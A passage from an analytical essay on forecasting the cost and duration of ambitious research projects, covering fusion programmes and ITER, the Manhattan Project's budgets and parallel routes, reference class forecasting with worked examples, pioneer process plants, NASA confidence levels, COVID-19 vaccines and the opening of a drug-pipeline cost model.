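A second test comes from inertial fusion, in which lasers or particle beams crush a tiny pellet of fuel. The Department of Energy funded it mainly for weapons research, and Dean writes in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* that it fared considerably better than magnetic fusion after 1980, with many new facilities. Officials predicted in 1975 that it would reach breakeven in 1978, and by 1979 they expected it between 1984 and 1988. Dean describes the $2.2 billion National Ignition Facility, then under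 construction in California, as aiming to ignite a pellet some time after 2010. The facility first got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers delivered to it in December 2022, at least 34 years after the dates given in 1979. The estimates were far too early even though the government built the machines. The comparison is imperfect, because a weapons programme need not spend its money in the way that would reach breakeven soonest.

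The history of abandoned designs also counts against the early estimates. In the 1950s, when researchers thought it would be fairly simple to confine a plasma, some predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. Of the three original American designs, Los Alamos gave up the Z-pinch in the early 1970s because nobody could keep its plasma stable, and Princeton converted the stellarator into a tokamak. In 1976 ERDA listed five main physics problems for the tokamak: heating, energy loss from the plasma, plasma shape, impurities and fuelling. By 1990 Baldwin and colleagues had added the control of disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and can damage the machine, and the need to drive the plasma's current continuously, since the standard method works only in pulses.

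Materials are a more ambiguous case. Fusion neutrons damage the reactor's walls, so engineers need an intense source of these neutrons to test which materials can survive. ERDA planned to have one running by 1981 for $25.4 million. In 1990 such a source was still on the list of machines to build, at about $300 million. The delay reflects a lack of money at least as much as technical difficulty, but it also means that nobody had found out how hard the materials problem was. When a programme is underfunded, researchers discover obstacles late, so their estimates can stay optimistic for longer.

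The evidence suggests that full funding would have brought larger machines much sooner, but probably not a demonstration plant by 1998. ERDA's reference schedule left only three to seven years between the start of one major machine and the start of the next, and it made no allowance for delays like those the funded work had already had. Reference class forecasting is the way to estimate how much longer such a schedule should be.

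### ITER

Governments did commit to one of the later machines, ITER. Its estimated cost in 1989 was $4.9 billion, or about $6.3 billion in 1997 prices. By 1997 the estimate was $11.4 billion, 1.8 times the inflation-adjusted figure, though it was for the total project and may have covered more than construction. The United States left the project in 1998 and later rejoined, and the partners settled on a smaller machine.

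The seven partners that agreed in 2006 to build ITER in France expected a first plasma in 2016, and later moved the date to 2025. In 2024 the project's managers presented a new schedule, with research operation starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039. If the new date holds, the wait from signing to first operation will be 28 years, 2.8 times the original estimate of 10, although the machine should be more complete in 2034 than the one planned for 2016. Contractors had to repair badly fitting sections of the vacuum vessel and cracked cooling pipes. The parts were also harder to fit together because the partners had divided the manufacturing among themselves so that each could gain experience. A shortage of money was not the main cause of the delay. The delay reflects both the difficulty of fusion and the difficulty of running a project through seven governments, and a budget has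 to cover both.

Assembly has recently gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core in July, almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they fitted the seventh on 25 and 26 November and expect to install the last two by spring or mid-2027. However, the July installation was early only against a schedule that the project had already pushed back. BFM.ru's *Анатолий Красильников, ИТЭР* (2026) warns, in its introduction to an interview with Anatoly Krasilnikov of ITER, that even dozens of countries together cannot guarantee a start by 2035.

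ITER will not generate electricity. Its nearest equivalent in the 1976 plan is the engineering test reactor, which ERDA expected to run in 1988.

### Private companies

Fusion companies raised $4.5 billion from private investors in a single year, according to a Financial Times item reprinted in nuclear-news' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026). That is more than the average annual budget of Logic III, which Congress declined to fund. The Logic III budget averaged $740 million a year, or about $3.7 billion today, since US prices have risen about fivefold since 1978. ERDA thought this level of spending would deliver a demonstration plant in about two decades. However, ERDA planned for 21 years of steady spending, with most of the construction money going to one main design and a few rivals. The private total covers only one year of fundraising and is shared among more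 than 50 companies.

The companies promise much faster results than any government plan. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, originally set 2025 as its target for getting more energy out of its SPARC tokamak than it puts into the plasma. In 2025 it gave the date as 2027. The two-year delay is small by the standards of the field, but SPARC is an experiment, and the company's first power plant is not due until the 2030s.

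Helion, a company in Washington state, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Worrall (2026), in *Helion Admits Technical Problems are Delaying their Nuclear Fusion Timetable*, reports that the company has acknowledged delays. He was writing for a climate-sceptic blog hostile to such ventures, so his account needs confirmation. Outsiders will be able to check Helion's date, unlike ERDA's, because the company's contract with Microsoft sets the year in which the power is due.

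## Spending more to finish sooner: the Manhattan Project

In a crash programme, managers set the finish date first and then spend whatever is needed to meet it. They start several approaches at once and build factories before anyone knows whether the process inside will work. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It finished close to the predicted date but cost nearly five times the estimate President Roosevelt had approved.

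A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium as its explosive. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate it by physical means. Plutonium forms when uranium is left in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, and chemists can extract it afterwards. In 1941 nobody had isolated more than a microscopic trace of either.

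### Estimates of the cost

In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941), chaired by the physicist Arthur Compton, estimated that a plant to separate uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million and the rest of the work about $30 million. The committee multiplied the number of units by the cost of each, as the genome planners did later. For one type of centrifuge, 22,000 machines at $2,000 each came to $44 million for a plant producing a kilogram a day. But engineers had only begun to test a preliminary version of the machine, and the committee could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235.

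By May 1942 there were five candidate methods for making the explosive. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, reports that James Conant, who helped to direct the research, estimated that taking all five to production would cost $500 million. Four months later, Leslie Groves, the Army engineer chosen to run the project, heard that nobody expected the cost to reach $100 million. He recalls this in a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), and adds that a superior told him the basic research was finished. The lower figure may have covered only part of the work, since the Army's job at first was to build and run the plants.

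Roosevelt approved full-scale construction in December 1942 based on a third figure. In its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), the Military Policy Committee, chaired by the science administrator Vannevar Bush, put the whole programme at about $400 million, but warned that unknown factors ruled out even an approximate estimate. The committee gave two reasons why its figure had risen since June. Physicists now thought an efficient bomb needed about 25 kilograms of explosive instead of 5 to 10, so the plants had to be larger. The committee had also hoped to narrow four methods to one or two within six months, but had felt safe dropping only one.

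By the end of 1945 the project had cost $1.89 billion, according to Brookings. That is 4.7 times the $400 million estimate, or about 4.5 times after adjusting for inflation. It is 13 to 21 times the Academy's total, also after inflation. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, separates the cost of plant from the cost of operations, which allows a comparison with the construction estimates of December 1942:

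| Plant | Estimate | Actual plant cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (uranium-235) | $150 million | $458 million | 3.1 |
| Piles (plutonium) | $100 million | $340 million | 3.4 |
| Electromagnetic (uranium-235) | $10 million | $301 million | 30 |
| Heavy water (a backup material for piles) | $20 million | $16 million | 0.8 |

Heavy water was the only product on the list that anyone had already made industrially, at a plant in Norway, and the only one that cost less than its estimate. The electromagnetic ratio mostly reflects a change of plan, since the $10 million was for a small plant producing 100 grams a day, which the committee already expected to enlarge. The diffusion plant and the piles are fairer tests, and each cost a little more than three times its estimate.

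### Estimates of the date

The predicted dates were much more accurate. In May 1941, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* gave better than even odds of achieving a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, perhaps within 18 months if the work had enough support. Physicists in Chicago achieved it in December 1942, about two weeks after the 18 months ended. Compton's group also expected no bomb before 1945, according to Atomic Archive's history *The Manhattan Project*. In November 1941, the Academy's committee predicted that bombs would be available in three or four years "if all possible effort" went into the work, or between late 1944 and late 1945.

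Bush was more optimistic in March 1942, when his report to Roosevelt assumed completion in 1944. By December his committee saw only an extremely small chance of reaching a production rate of one bomb a month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Groves's team tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Army used two more in August. The forecast was wrong by only weeks, though nobody can score it exactly because the committee gave no numerical probabilities.

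The Manhattan Project kept to its dates partly by exceeding its budget. When uranium production looked too slow in the summer of 1944, Groves added a plant that used yet another method, thermal diffusion, for about $16 million. Fusion researchers, by contrast, had to postpone their machines when Congress withheld money. The accuracy of a cost or date estimate therefore depends both on the forecasters' skill and on which one, the cost or the date, managers are free to change.

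### What the money bought

Wellerstein calculates that about 80 percent of the money went to plants for making the explosives. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 percent, and other research and development received another 4 percent, for a combined total of about $144 million. The project's $1.89 billion total is a poor guide to the cost of solving a research problem, because most of it paid for industrial production.

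However, $144 million would be too low a price for finding out whether a bomb would work. The reviewers who advised the Military Policy Committee thought that only an explosive quantity of uranium-235, at least 13 kilograms, could give more certainty than theory already did. Producing that much required a factory. The July test used plutonium. The Hanford plutonium works, Los Alamos and the other research together cost about $530 million. In hindsight, that is roughly what the proof cost, excluding raw materials and overheads. The rest of the money paid for a fallback in case the plutonium route failed, and for the capacity to make more bombs.

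Dividing the total by the number of bombs is also misleading. The project had built four by August 1945, at an average of about $470 million each. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) budgeted $697 million for the next year's operations and hoped to have a plutonium bomb ready every ten days. At that rate, each further bomb would have cost less than $20 million.

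### Parallel routes

Planners who don't know which approach will work can fund several at once. If route *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ and the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose three routes have chances of success of 50, 40 and 30 percent. The chance that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 79 percent. The first two alone would give 70 percent, so the third adds only 9 percentage points, even though it may cost as much as the others.

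Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose each route keeps the same overall chance of success, but there is a 20 percent risk of an obstacle that would defeat all three. Without the obstacle, the individual chances must be 62.5, 50 and 37.5 percent, and at least one route works 88 percent of the time. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance of no obstacle gives 71 percent instead of 79. Adding more routes could never raise the result above 80 percent.

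Conant judged the five methods of May 1942 about equally likely to succeed. If each had an independent 50 percent chance, the probability that at least one would work was 97 percent. But the methods shared risks. Physicists put the probability that uranium-235 would explode at 95 percent or better, and building more separation plants could not raise it. The piles offered some protection because they made plutonium instead, but plutonium might also have failed to explode. Every method also depended on a working bomb design, and when the estimate of how much explosive was needed went up, all the plants had to be larger.

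It was also hard to choose a favourite. In 1941 the Academy's committee considered the centrifuge further advanced than its main rival, diffusion, but the project abandoned the centrifuge a year later. The reviewers of November 1942 rated diffusion the best method overall and considered the electromagnetic method impractical at its existing capacity, because producing a kilogram a day would have required at least 22,000 separation cells. Yet by April 1945 the electromagnetic plant was doing the final enrichment of the uranium, and the diffusion plants were starting to supply it with partly enriched material. The formula misses the benefit of combining methods because it treats each one as a complete success or a complete failure. Groves wrote that he and his colleagues had expected at least one of the three main methods to prove unworkable, but none did.

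### When parallel research pays

Parallel work can save money as well as time. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), written for RAND, recommends it when the advance is large, when nobody knows which design is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 paper, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and testing it shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes only one design, choosing a good one if it has any.

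| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often keeps the Air Force from developing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three are best.

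Scherer objects that Nelson did not consider trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first is poor, and a third only when the second is poor, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. On these figures, working in sequence is better if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about half a million dollars. The number of parallel routes should therefore depend on how much an earlier answer is worth. Conant applied the same reasoning to the bomb, arguing that if it would decide the war, there was virtually no limit to what the country should spend.

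The Manhattan Project met Nelson's first two conditions but not the third. Its managers could not learn enough from cheap prototypes to discard the weaker methods, so they built several methods at full scale. This saved time and protected the project if one method failed, but it was very expensive.

Finishing a project sooner does not always cost more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted to Scherer and others that the quickest approach was also the cheapest, because a longer project pays overheads for more years, as in ERDA's slower fusion plans. Beyond some point, though, saving more time costs more money, partly because each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

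### Steps that money cannot skip

Pursuing several routes at once shortens a project only where the routes are alternatives. If a project has four steps that each take at least six months and depend on the result of the one before, it will last at least two years however many teams work on each step. Uranium had to stay in the Hanford piles for about three months before chemists could extract the plutonium. The Academy's committee estimated that one type of diffusion plant would have to run for 100 days before it produced steadily.

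Managers can overlap some steps by accepting more risk. The Manhattan Project went from laboratory work to full-scale factories without building pilot plants, and *The Manhattan Project* describes the result as "intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting". The government also committed itself to the plutonium factory at Hanford before Los Alamos had a workable design for a plutonium bomb. The simpler design fired one piece of fissile material into another, but plutonium emits stray neutrons that would have set it off too early. A plutonium bomb needed implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a sphere of plutonium from all sides. Los Alamos reorganised in July 1944 to develop implosion. Without it, the plutonium would have been useless during the war.

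### How unusual the conditions were

By 1941 the physics was largely known. Compton's committee considered an explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The goal was also easy to test, since a bomb either explodes with enormous force or does not. Some people have proposed a similar project for alignment research, which has no theory as settled and no test as clear.

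War and secrecy removed the usual limit on the budget. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) recounts that Bush told Roosevelt that defending the request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, and advised him to obtain money he could spend at his own discretion. A programme that had to return to Congress after its costs had tripled might have lost a plant or been delayed by a year. The project is famous because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often crash programmes work.

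The Apollo programme had a fixed deadline and a more open budget. In 1961 engineers at NASA, the US space agency, estimated that landing people on the Moon by the end of the decade would cost roughly $10 billion to $12 billion. By most accounts James Webb, who ran the agency, nearly doubled the figure and told Congress it would cost about $20 billion. The first landing took place in July 1969, and the programme eventually cost about $25 billion, unadjusted for inflation, which was about 1.25 times Webb's estimate but more than twice the engineers'. The amount Webb added covered most of the increase over the engineers' estimate, but he chose it by judging how far such estimates fall short, not by calculating particular risks.

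## Correcting a plan with the overruns of past projects

Reference class forecasting makes the kind of correction Webb made to the Apollo estimate, but bases it on records instead of judgment. A forecaster collects the overruns of similar past projects and uses their distribution to raise the new estimate. Since 2004 the British government has required local authorities seeking funds for large transport projects to correct their estimates this way.

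### Why estimates come out low

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as a paper in 1979) described the planning fallacy, in which people who rely on the inside view underestimate what a project will take. Buehler (1994) stresses that people do this even when they know that most similar projects have run late. The builders of the Channel Tunnel predicted that trains would run between London and Paris in June 1993, at a cost of £4.9 billion. By the time Buehler wrote, the expected cost had risen to at least £10 billion and the opening date had slipped to May 1994.

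Projects overrun partly because many unlikely mishaps add up to a likely delay. If ten independent mishaps could each delay a building's opening, and each has a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent, but a planner who considers them one at a time sees ten unlikely events. Kahneman and Tversky add that a safety margin rarely solves the problem, because people choose a margin that keeps them too close to their first estimate.

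Promoters may also deliberately keep an estimate low to win approval, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. For example, when cities compete for national rail money, the only city to submit realistic costs would probably lose.

Flyvbjerg argues that bad data and poor models cannot explain the overruns. Errors from those causes should average about zero and shrink as methods improve, but average overruns are well above zero. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that nine out of ten of 258 transport projects in 20 countries cost more than planned, with no improvement over 70 years. But in the larger dataset of *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), overruns grew over time for dams, shrank for rail, and showed no significant trend for six other project types, though some of the groups were small.

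The average overrun is also weaker evidence of bias than Flyvbjerg suggests. Suppose three proposals will each cost $100 million, and their estimates are $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. If a funder approves only the two with the lowest estimates, the average overrun will be 12.5 percent, even though nobody was optimistic or lied.

Optimism and deliberate underestimation push estimates in the same direction, so we can't tell them apart by the size of an overrun. It helps more to see how estimates respond to different incentives or information. Kahneman's textbook team wrote down its guesses privately, with no funder to persuade, and was still wrong by a factor of four. Kahneman and Tversky report that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, college students on average expected to outperform 84 percent of their peers.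 Students who had first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings 20 percent lower. The reminder would have given someone who was exaggerating on purpose no reason to lower their rating.

Most of the evidence for deliberate underestimation comes from interviews in which project managers said that competition for funds pushes them to present low costs. An auditor could look for further evidence by comparing a promoter's internal estimates with the published ones, or by comparing estimates from people who must pay for overruns with estimates from people who don't.

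Researchers still disagree about how much optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation each contribute to overruns. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mixed evidence for optimism bias, including some studies in which estimators were too pessimistic. One study found no sign of optimism and concluded by elimination, without direct evidence, that strategic misrepresentation caused the errors. Other researchers blame complexity and plain error. The cause matters because an honest planner will accept a correction, but a dishonest one can anticipate it and submit an even lower figure.

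### From past overruns to a budget

Suppose an agency plans a research facility that its engineers price at $400 million in constant dollars, without any contingency. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, here ten completed laboratories of similar size and novelty. For each, the forecaster divides the actual cost by the estimate made at the same stage of planning, in constant prices, and sorts the results:

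0.95, 1.00, 1.10, 1.15, 1.25, 1.35, 1.50, 1.70, 2.20, 3.50

This list of ratios is the probability distribution. The agency decides what risk of exceeding the budget it will accept, and the forecaster finds the ratio that only that share of past projects in the class exceeded.

| Accepted risk of exceeding the budget | Ratio | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | $500 million |
| 20% | 1.70 | $680 million |
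| 10% | 2.20 | $880 million |

The uplift, or the increase over the original estimate, is 70 percent at a 20 percent risk. The mean ratio is 1.57, so an agency that funds many such facilities should expect to spend an average of about $628 million on each. With only ten cases, the budget for a 10 percent risk depends almost entirely on one or two past projects, so a forecaster would want more cases.

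Flyvbjerg's British uplifts for roads came from 172 completed projects. A road authority willing to accept a 50 percent risk of exceeding its budget needed to add 15 percent to its cost estimate. Reducing the risk to 20 percent required adding 32 percent, and reducing it to 10 percent required adding 45 percent. For rail, the uplifts for the same risks were 40, 57 and 68 percent.

Consultants first used these uplifts in October 2004, to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. They were right to leave out the promoter's allowance, since including it would have counted the same risk twice.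 They thought their figures were probably still too low, because the uplifts came from estimates made at the decision to build, and the tram plan had not reached that stage. Edinburgh opened a single, shorter route in 2014, so the forecast was never tested directly.

This procedure gives no weight to what engineers know about the particular project, except through their original estimate. Kahneman and Tversky's earlier version does. The expert makes an intuitive prediction, and the analyst moves it towards the class average:

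corrected prediction = class average + ρ × (intuitive prediction − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such experts' past predictions and the results. An expert's opinion adds nothing if ρ is 0 and needs no correction if ρ is 1. Suppose the facility's engineers expect an overrun of only 1.10 because they have a good contractor, and their past predictions correlated with outcomes at 0.3. The corrected ratio is 1.57 + 0.3 × (1.10 − 1.57), or about 1.43, which gives an expected cost of $572 million. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if the team had evidence that it estimates significantly better than the teams in the reference class did.

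### What the records show

The best data are on construction. In Flyvbjerg's sample of 258 transport projects, cost overruns averaged 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* (2013) reports that the rail average fell to 34 percent when researchers enlarged the database to 806 projects. Restricting the class to one country lowers the average again. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5 percent, with individual projects ranging from 40 percent under the estimate to 164 percent over.

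Flyvbjerg's later database covers 16,000 projects of many kinds, according to the Lowy Institute. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5 percent of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both, and that the mean cost overrun was 62 percent. An extract from Flyvbjerg's book in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* says that nuclear power plants run 120 percent over budget on average and take 65 percent longer than planned. Cantarelli and colleagues cite averages for dams and the Olympic Games.

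| Reference class | Average ratio of actual to estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Dutch transport projects | 1.17 |
| Roads worldwide | 1.20 |
| Rail worldwide, 806-project database | 1.34 |
| Rail worldwide, 258-project database | 1.45 |
| Information technology | 1.8 |
| Dams | 1.96 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.20 |
| Olympic Games | 2.57 |

A $1 billion plan would become anything from $1.17 billion to $2.57 billion, depending on which row the forecaster considered most similar.

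Average overruns also hide the risk of extreme ones, which differs greatly between types of project. Solar, wind and road projects seldom go disastrously wrong, but nuclear plants, dams, defence projects, Olympic Games and IT systems sometimes do. In the IT data of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 18 percent of projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, and their overruns averaged 447 percent. These projects account for roughly the whole average overrun, since 18 percent of 447 is about 80. The other 82 percent must have cost about what their planners estimated, on average. Adding 80 percent to every IT budget would therefore give most projects far too much and the disasters far too little.

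### Pioneer plants

The dataset closest to research covers first-of-a-kind industrial plants. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, RAND Corporation, 1981) draws on records from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America. Forty of the plants had usable cost histories, with 106 estimates made at different stages. The RAND team adjusted the estimates for inflation, changes in planned output, new regulations, strikes and bad weather.

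| Stage at which the estimate was made | Number of estimates | Average share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7 | 49% |
| Class 1 | 18 | 62% |
| Class 2 | 30 | 78% |
| Class 3 | 27 | 83% |
| Class 4, the most detailed | 24 | 93% |

The average research-stage estimate was about half of what the plant cost, whereas engineers conventionally expected the earliest estimates to be within 40 percent of the actual cost. Merrow and colleagues found that outside factors explained only about a quarter of the total shortfall, although companies often blame inflation, regulators and strikes for such errors.

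They then used regression to find out which features of a plant went with low estimates. Their equation predicts the ratio of estimated to actual cost:

ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111E − dP

N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes to technology nobody has used commercially. I is a score from 0 to 5 for trouble with impurities during development, C is the number of linked process steps, and E is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate includes. P measures how poorly engineers have defined the project and its site, from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (not at all). The coefficient of P, d, is 0.040 for a process that has left the laboratory stages and 0.064 for one that has not.

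For a fully defined five-step plant with no new technology, no impurity problems and one of the three items included, the ratio of estimated to actual cost is 1.02, so the estimate is about right. If half the cost goes on new technology, impurities score 4, definition scores 7 and the process is still in development, the ratio is 0.42, so the plant will probably cost about 2.4 times its estimate. Adjusting for each feature is more useful than applying a single average uplift, because it shows the forecaster which features make the plan unreliable.

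The equation accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the ratio. That figure probably overstates how well the equation would predict the ratio for new plants, since Merrow and colleagues fitted it to the same 40 plants after trying many other variables. They advised companies to fit similar equations to their own records. Even after construction, more than half the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after starting up.

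Private companies were spending their own money on these plants, so they had less reason to deceive a funder than a city bidding for a grant does. Their early estimates were still far too low, which suggests that missing information and optimism can produce large overruns without much deliberate underestimation.

### NASA's confidence levels

Since 2009 NASA has generally set budgets for its large projects at a 70 percent joint cost and schedule confidence level, meaning a 70 percent chance of finishing within both the budget and the deadline. Analysts attach costs and ranges of uncertainty to the tasks in the project's schedule, add specific risks, and simulate the project thousands of times. The joint confidence level is the share of simulations that meet both limits. Cost and schedule are correlated, because a late project has to keep paying its staff. If they were independent, a 70 percent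 chance of meeting each limit would give only a 49 percent chance of meeting both.

The method makes risks explicit, but it is still mostly an inside view. A simulation can't include a problem that nobody on the project has thought of, whereas past overruns reflect many such problems. In 2011, NASA replanned the James Webb Space Telescope for a launch in 2018 and a total cost of $8.8 billion. It launched in December 2021, and the total rose to about $9.7 billion. One miss doesn't refute a policy that expects three projects in ten to miss, so the policy has to be tested by whether about seven in ten succeed. GAO, the federal auditor, has kept NASA's management of major purchases on its high-risk list since 1990, so the confidence levels have not convinced it that the problem is under control.

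### Does the correction work?

Most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favour reference class forecasting. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, for instance, it improved on conventional cost forecasts, especially before the design was complete. In Iceland, where the road authority's estimates were already fairly accurate, one researcher saw no clear reason to adopt it. A long study of a Danish public megaproject found no improvement, partly because the estimators still had political interests in the result.

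A better estimate may also not lead to better decisions. An analysis of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain. Uplifts can also increase spending, since contractors tend to use up a reserve once they know it exists. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts and independent review.

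For open problems, the most important limitation in the review is that researchers have hardly tested the method outside engineering and construction.

### Applying it to discovery

The records above mostly cover projects that people finished and broadly knew how to build. This selection bias matters more for research, where failure is common. Suppose the agency planning the $400 million facility learns of two more laboratories like the ten in its class, both abandoned before completion. A budget of $680 million would have been enough for eight of the twelve, so the estimated chance of finishing within that budget falls from 80 percent to 67. Even with an unlimited budget, the chance of finishing is only 83 percent, because two never opened. No uplift can account for this, so the forecaster has to report the chance of completion separately.

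Information about failures is hard to find. In *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) cite the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion machine that the government cancelled after its cost rose far above early estimates that outside reviewers had checked. They complain that public records often give only the costs at the final investment decision and at completion. Earlier estimates, which a forecaster would need to judge a research plan, stay private.

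No fusion power plants have been completed, so Brown, Lux and Cowan's *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to Fusion power plant cost estimates* forms its reference class from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Woodruff and colleagues report that the class used for STEP, Britain's planned fusion plant, combines nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport works. They consider this mixture the only practical option at present, but nobody knows whether overruns in railways are a good guide to overruns in fusion. A narrower class would be more comparable but might contain only two or three projects.

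Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing percentage overruns instead of total costs as a partial solution. A telescope and a chemical plant have little in common, but the people planning them may make similar mistakes. This works for a planned facility, but an open problem with no credible plan has no estimate to multiply. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, with little or no relevant record to consult.

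A research programme often contains both kinds of uncertainty. Past overruns may give a reasonable budget for a particle accelerator, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that it will find a new particle. Even if ITER costs exactly what a corrected forecast predicts, that will not show whether fusion can produce affordable electricity.

### COVID-19 vaccines

A COVID-19 vaccine arrived much sooner than the record of past vaccines suggested in early 2020. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years, from the collection of the virus in 1963 to a licence in 1967, and many others had taken ten years or more. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine less than eleven months later, on 2 December. It was the first COVID-19 vaccine to be authorised after results from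 a full-scale trial.

A forecaster who treated four years, the time taken by the fastest earlier vaccine, as a minimum was making a mistake. Even if the new vaccine had been similar to, say, 20 earlier ones, it would have had a one in 21 chance of being the fastest. But to conclude that eleven months was likely, the forecaster also had to ask why earlier vaccines took so long and whether the same causes applied.

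Several causes of delay in past vaccine projects did not apply to COVID-19, and outsiders could see this by the spring of 2020. Scientists studying two related diseases, SARS and MERS, had already identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as a promising target, and by 2017 they had published a way to hold it in a shape useful for vaccines. This let vaccine developers skip years of preliminary work. Companies could also make messenger RNA vaccines, which carry instructions for building the protein, directly from the genetic sequence. The first human trial began in March.

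Money removed other delays. Developers normally wait for one trial's results before paying for the next, and build production lines only when a vaccine looks likely to succeed. In 2020 they overlapped the trials, and governments paid for doses in advance. The US government announced its programme, Operation Warp Speed, in May with a budget of about $10 billion. As with the plutonium works at Hanford, much of the spending would have been wasted if the product had failed.

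The pandemic itself shortened the trials, because researchers must wait for enough volunteers to fall ill, and this happens faster when infection is common. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. If 0.4 percent of the 22,000 people on placebo fall ill each month, there will be 88 cases a month and 160 cases in less than two months. At a tenth of that infection rate, reaching 160 would take about 18 months. In the spring nobody knew how many people would be infected in the autumn, but it was clear that a trial could be much faster during a large epidemic than for a rare disease.

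These differences justified a much earlier date, and some experts gave one. Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, said in early 2020 that a vaccine might take 12 to 18 months, which was close and, if anything, slightly too long.

Nobody could have known that the vaccine would work so well. No messenger RNA vaccine had yet been licensed, and the 95 percent protection in Pfizer's trial was far above the 50 percent minimum that US regulators had set. The same optimism failed badly for HIV. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Scientists knew the cause of the disease and later received large budgets, but the virus mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, and there is still no licensed vaccine. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have subtracted the waiting time from past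 vaccine timelines, but still needed to estimate separately the probability that a vaccine would work.

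## Costing a search in which most attempts fail: cancer and drug development

Drug developers have tested thousands of candidates and recorded what happened to them, so they can estimate the chance that a new one will work. The pipeline model uses those records to estimate the cost of one success. It treats development as a series of stages, each with a cost, a duration and an attrition rate, which is the share of candidates that fail there. Companies use the model for new drugs, and health funders have extended it to whole groups of diseases. The United States had no comparable record when it set out to conquer cancer in 1971, and it missed one target date after another.

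### The cost of one success

A candidate drug usually goes through laboratory and animal tests, then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on more patients, often thousands. A regulator then decides whether to approve it.

Let cᵢ be the cost of putting one candidate through stage *i*, and pᵢ the chance that it passes. The chance of approval for a candidate entering stage *i* is

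Pᵢ = pᵢ × pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₙ.

For each approval, an average of 1/Pᵢ candidates must enter stage *i*. The expected cost of one approval is therefore

c₁/P₁ + c₂/P₂ + … + cₙ/Pₙ.

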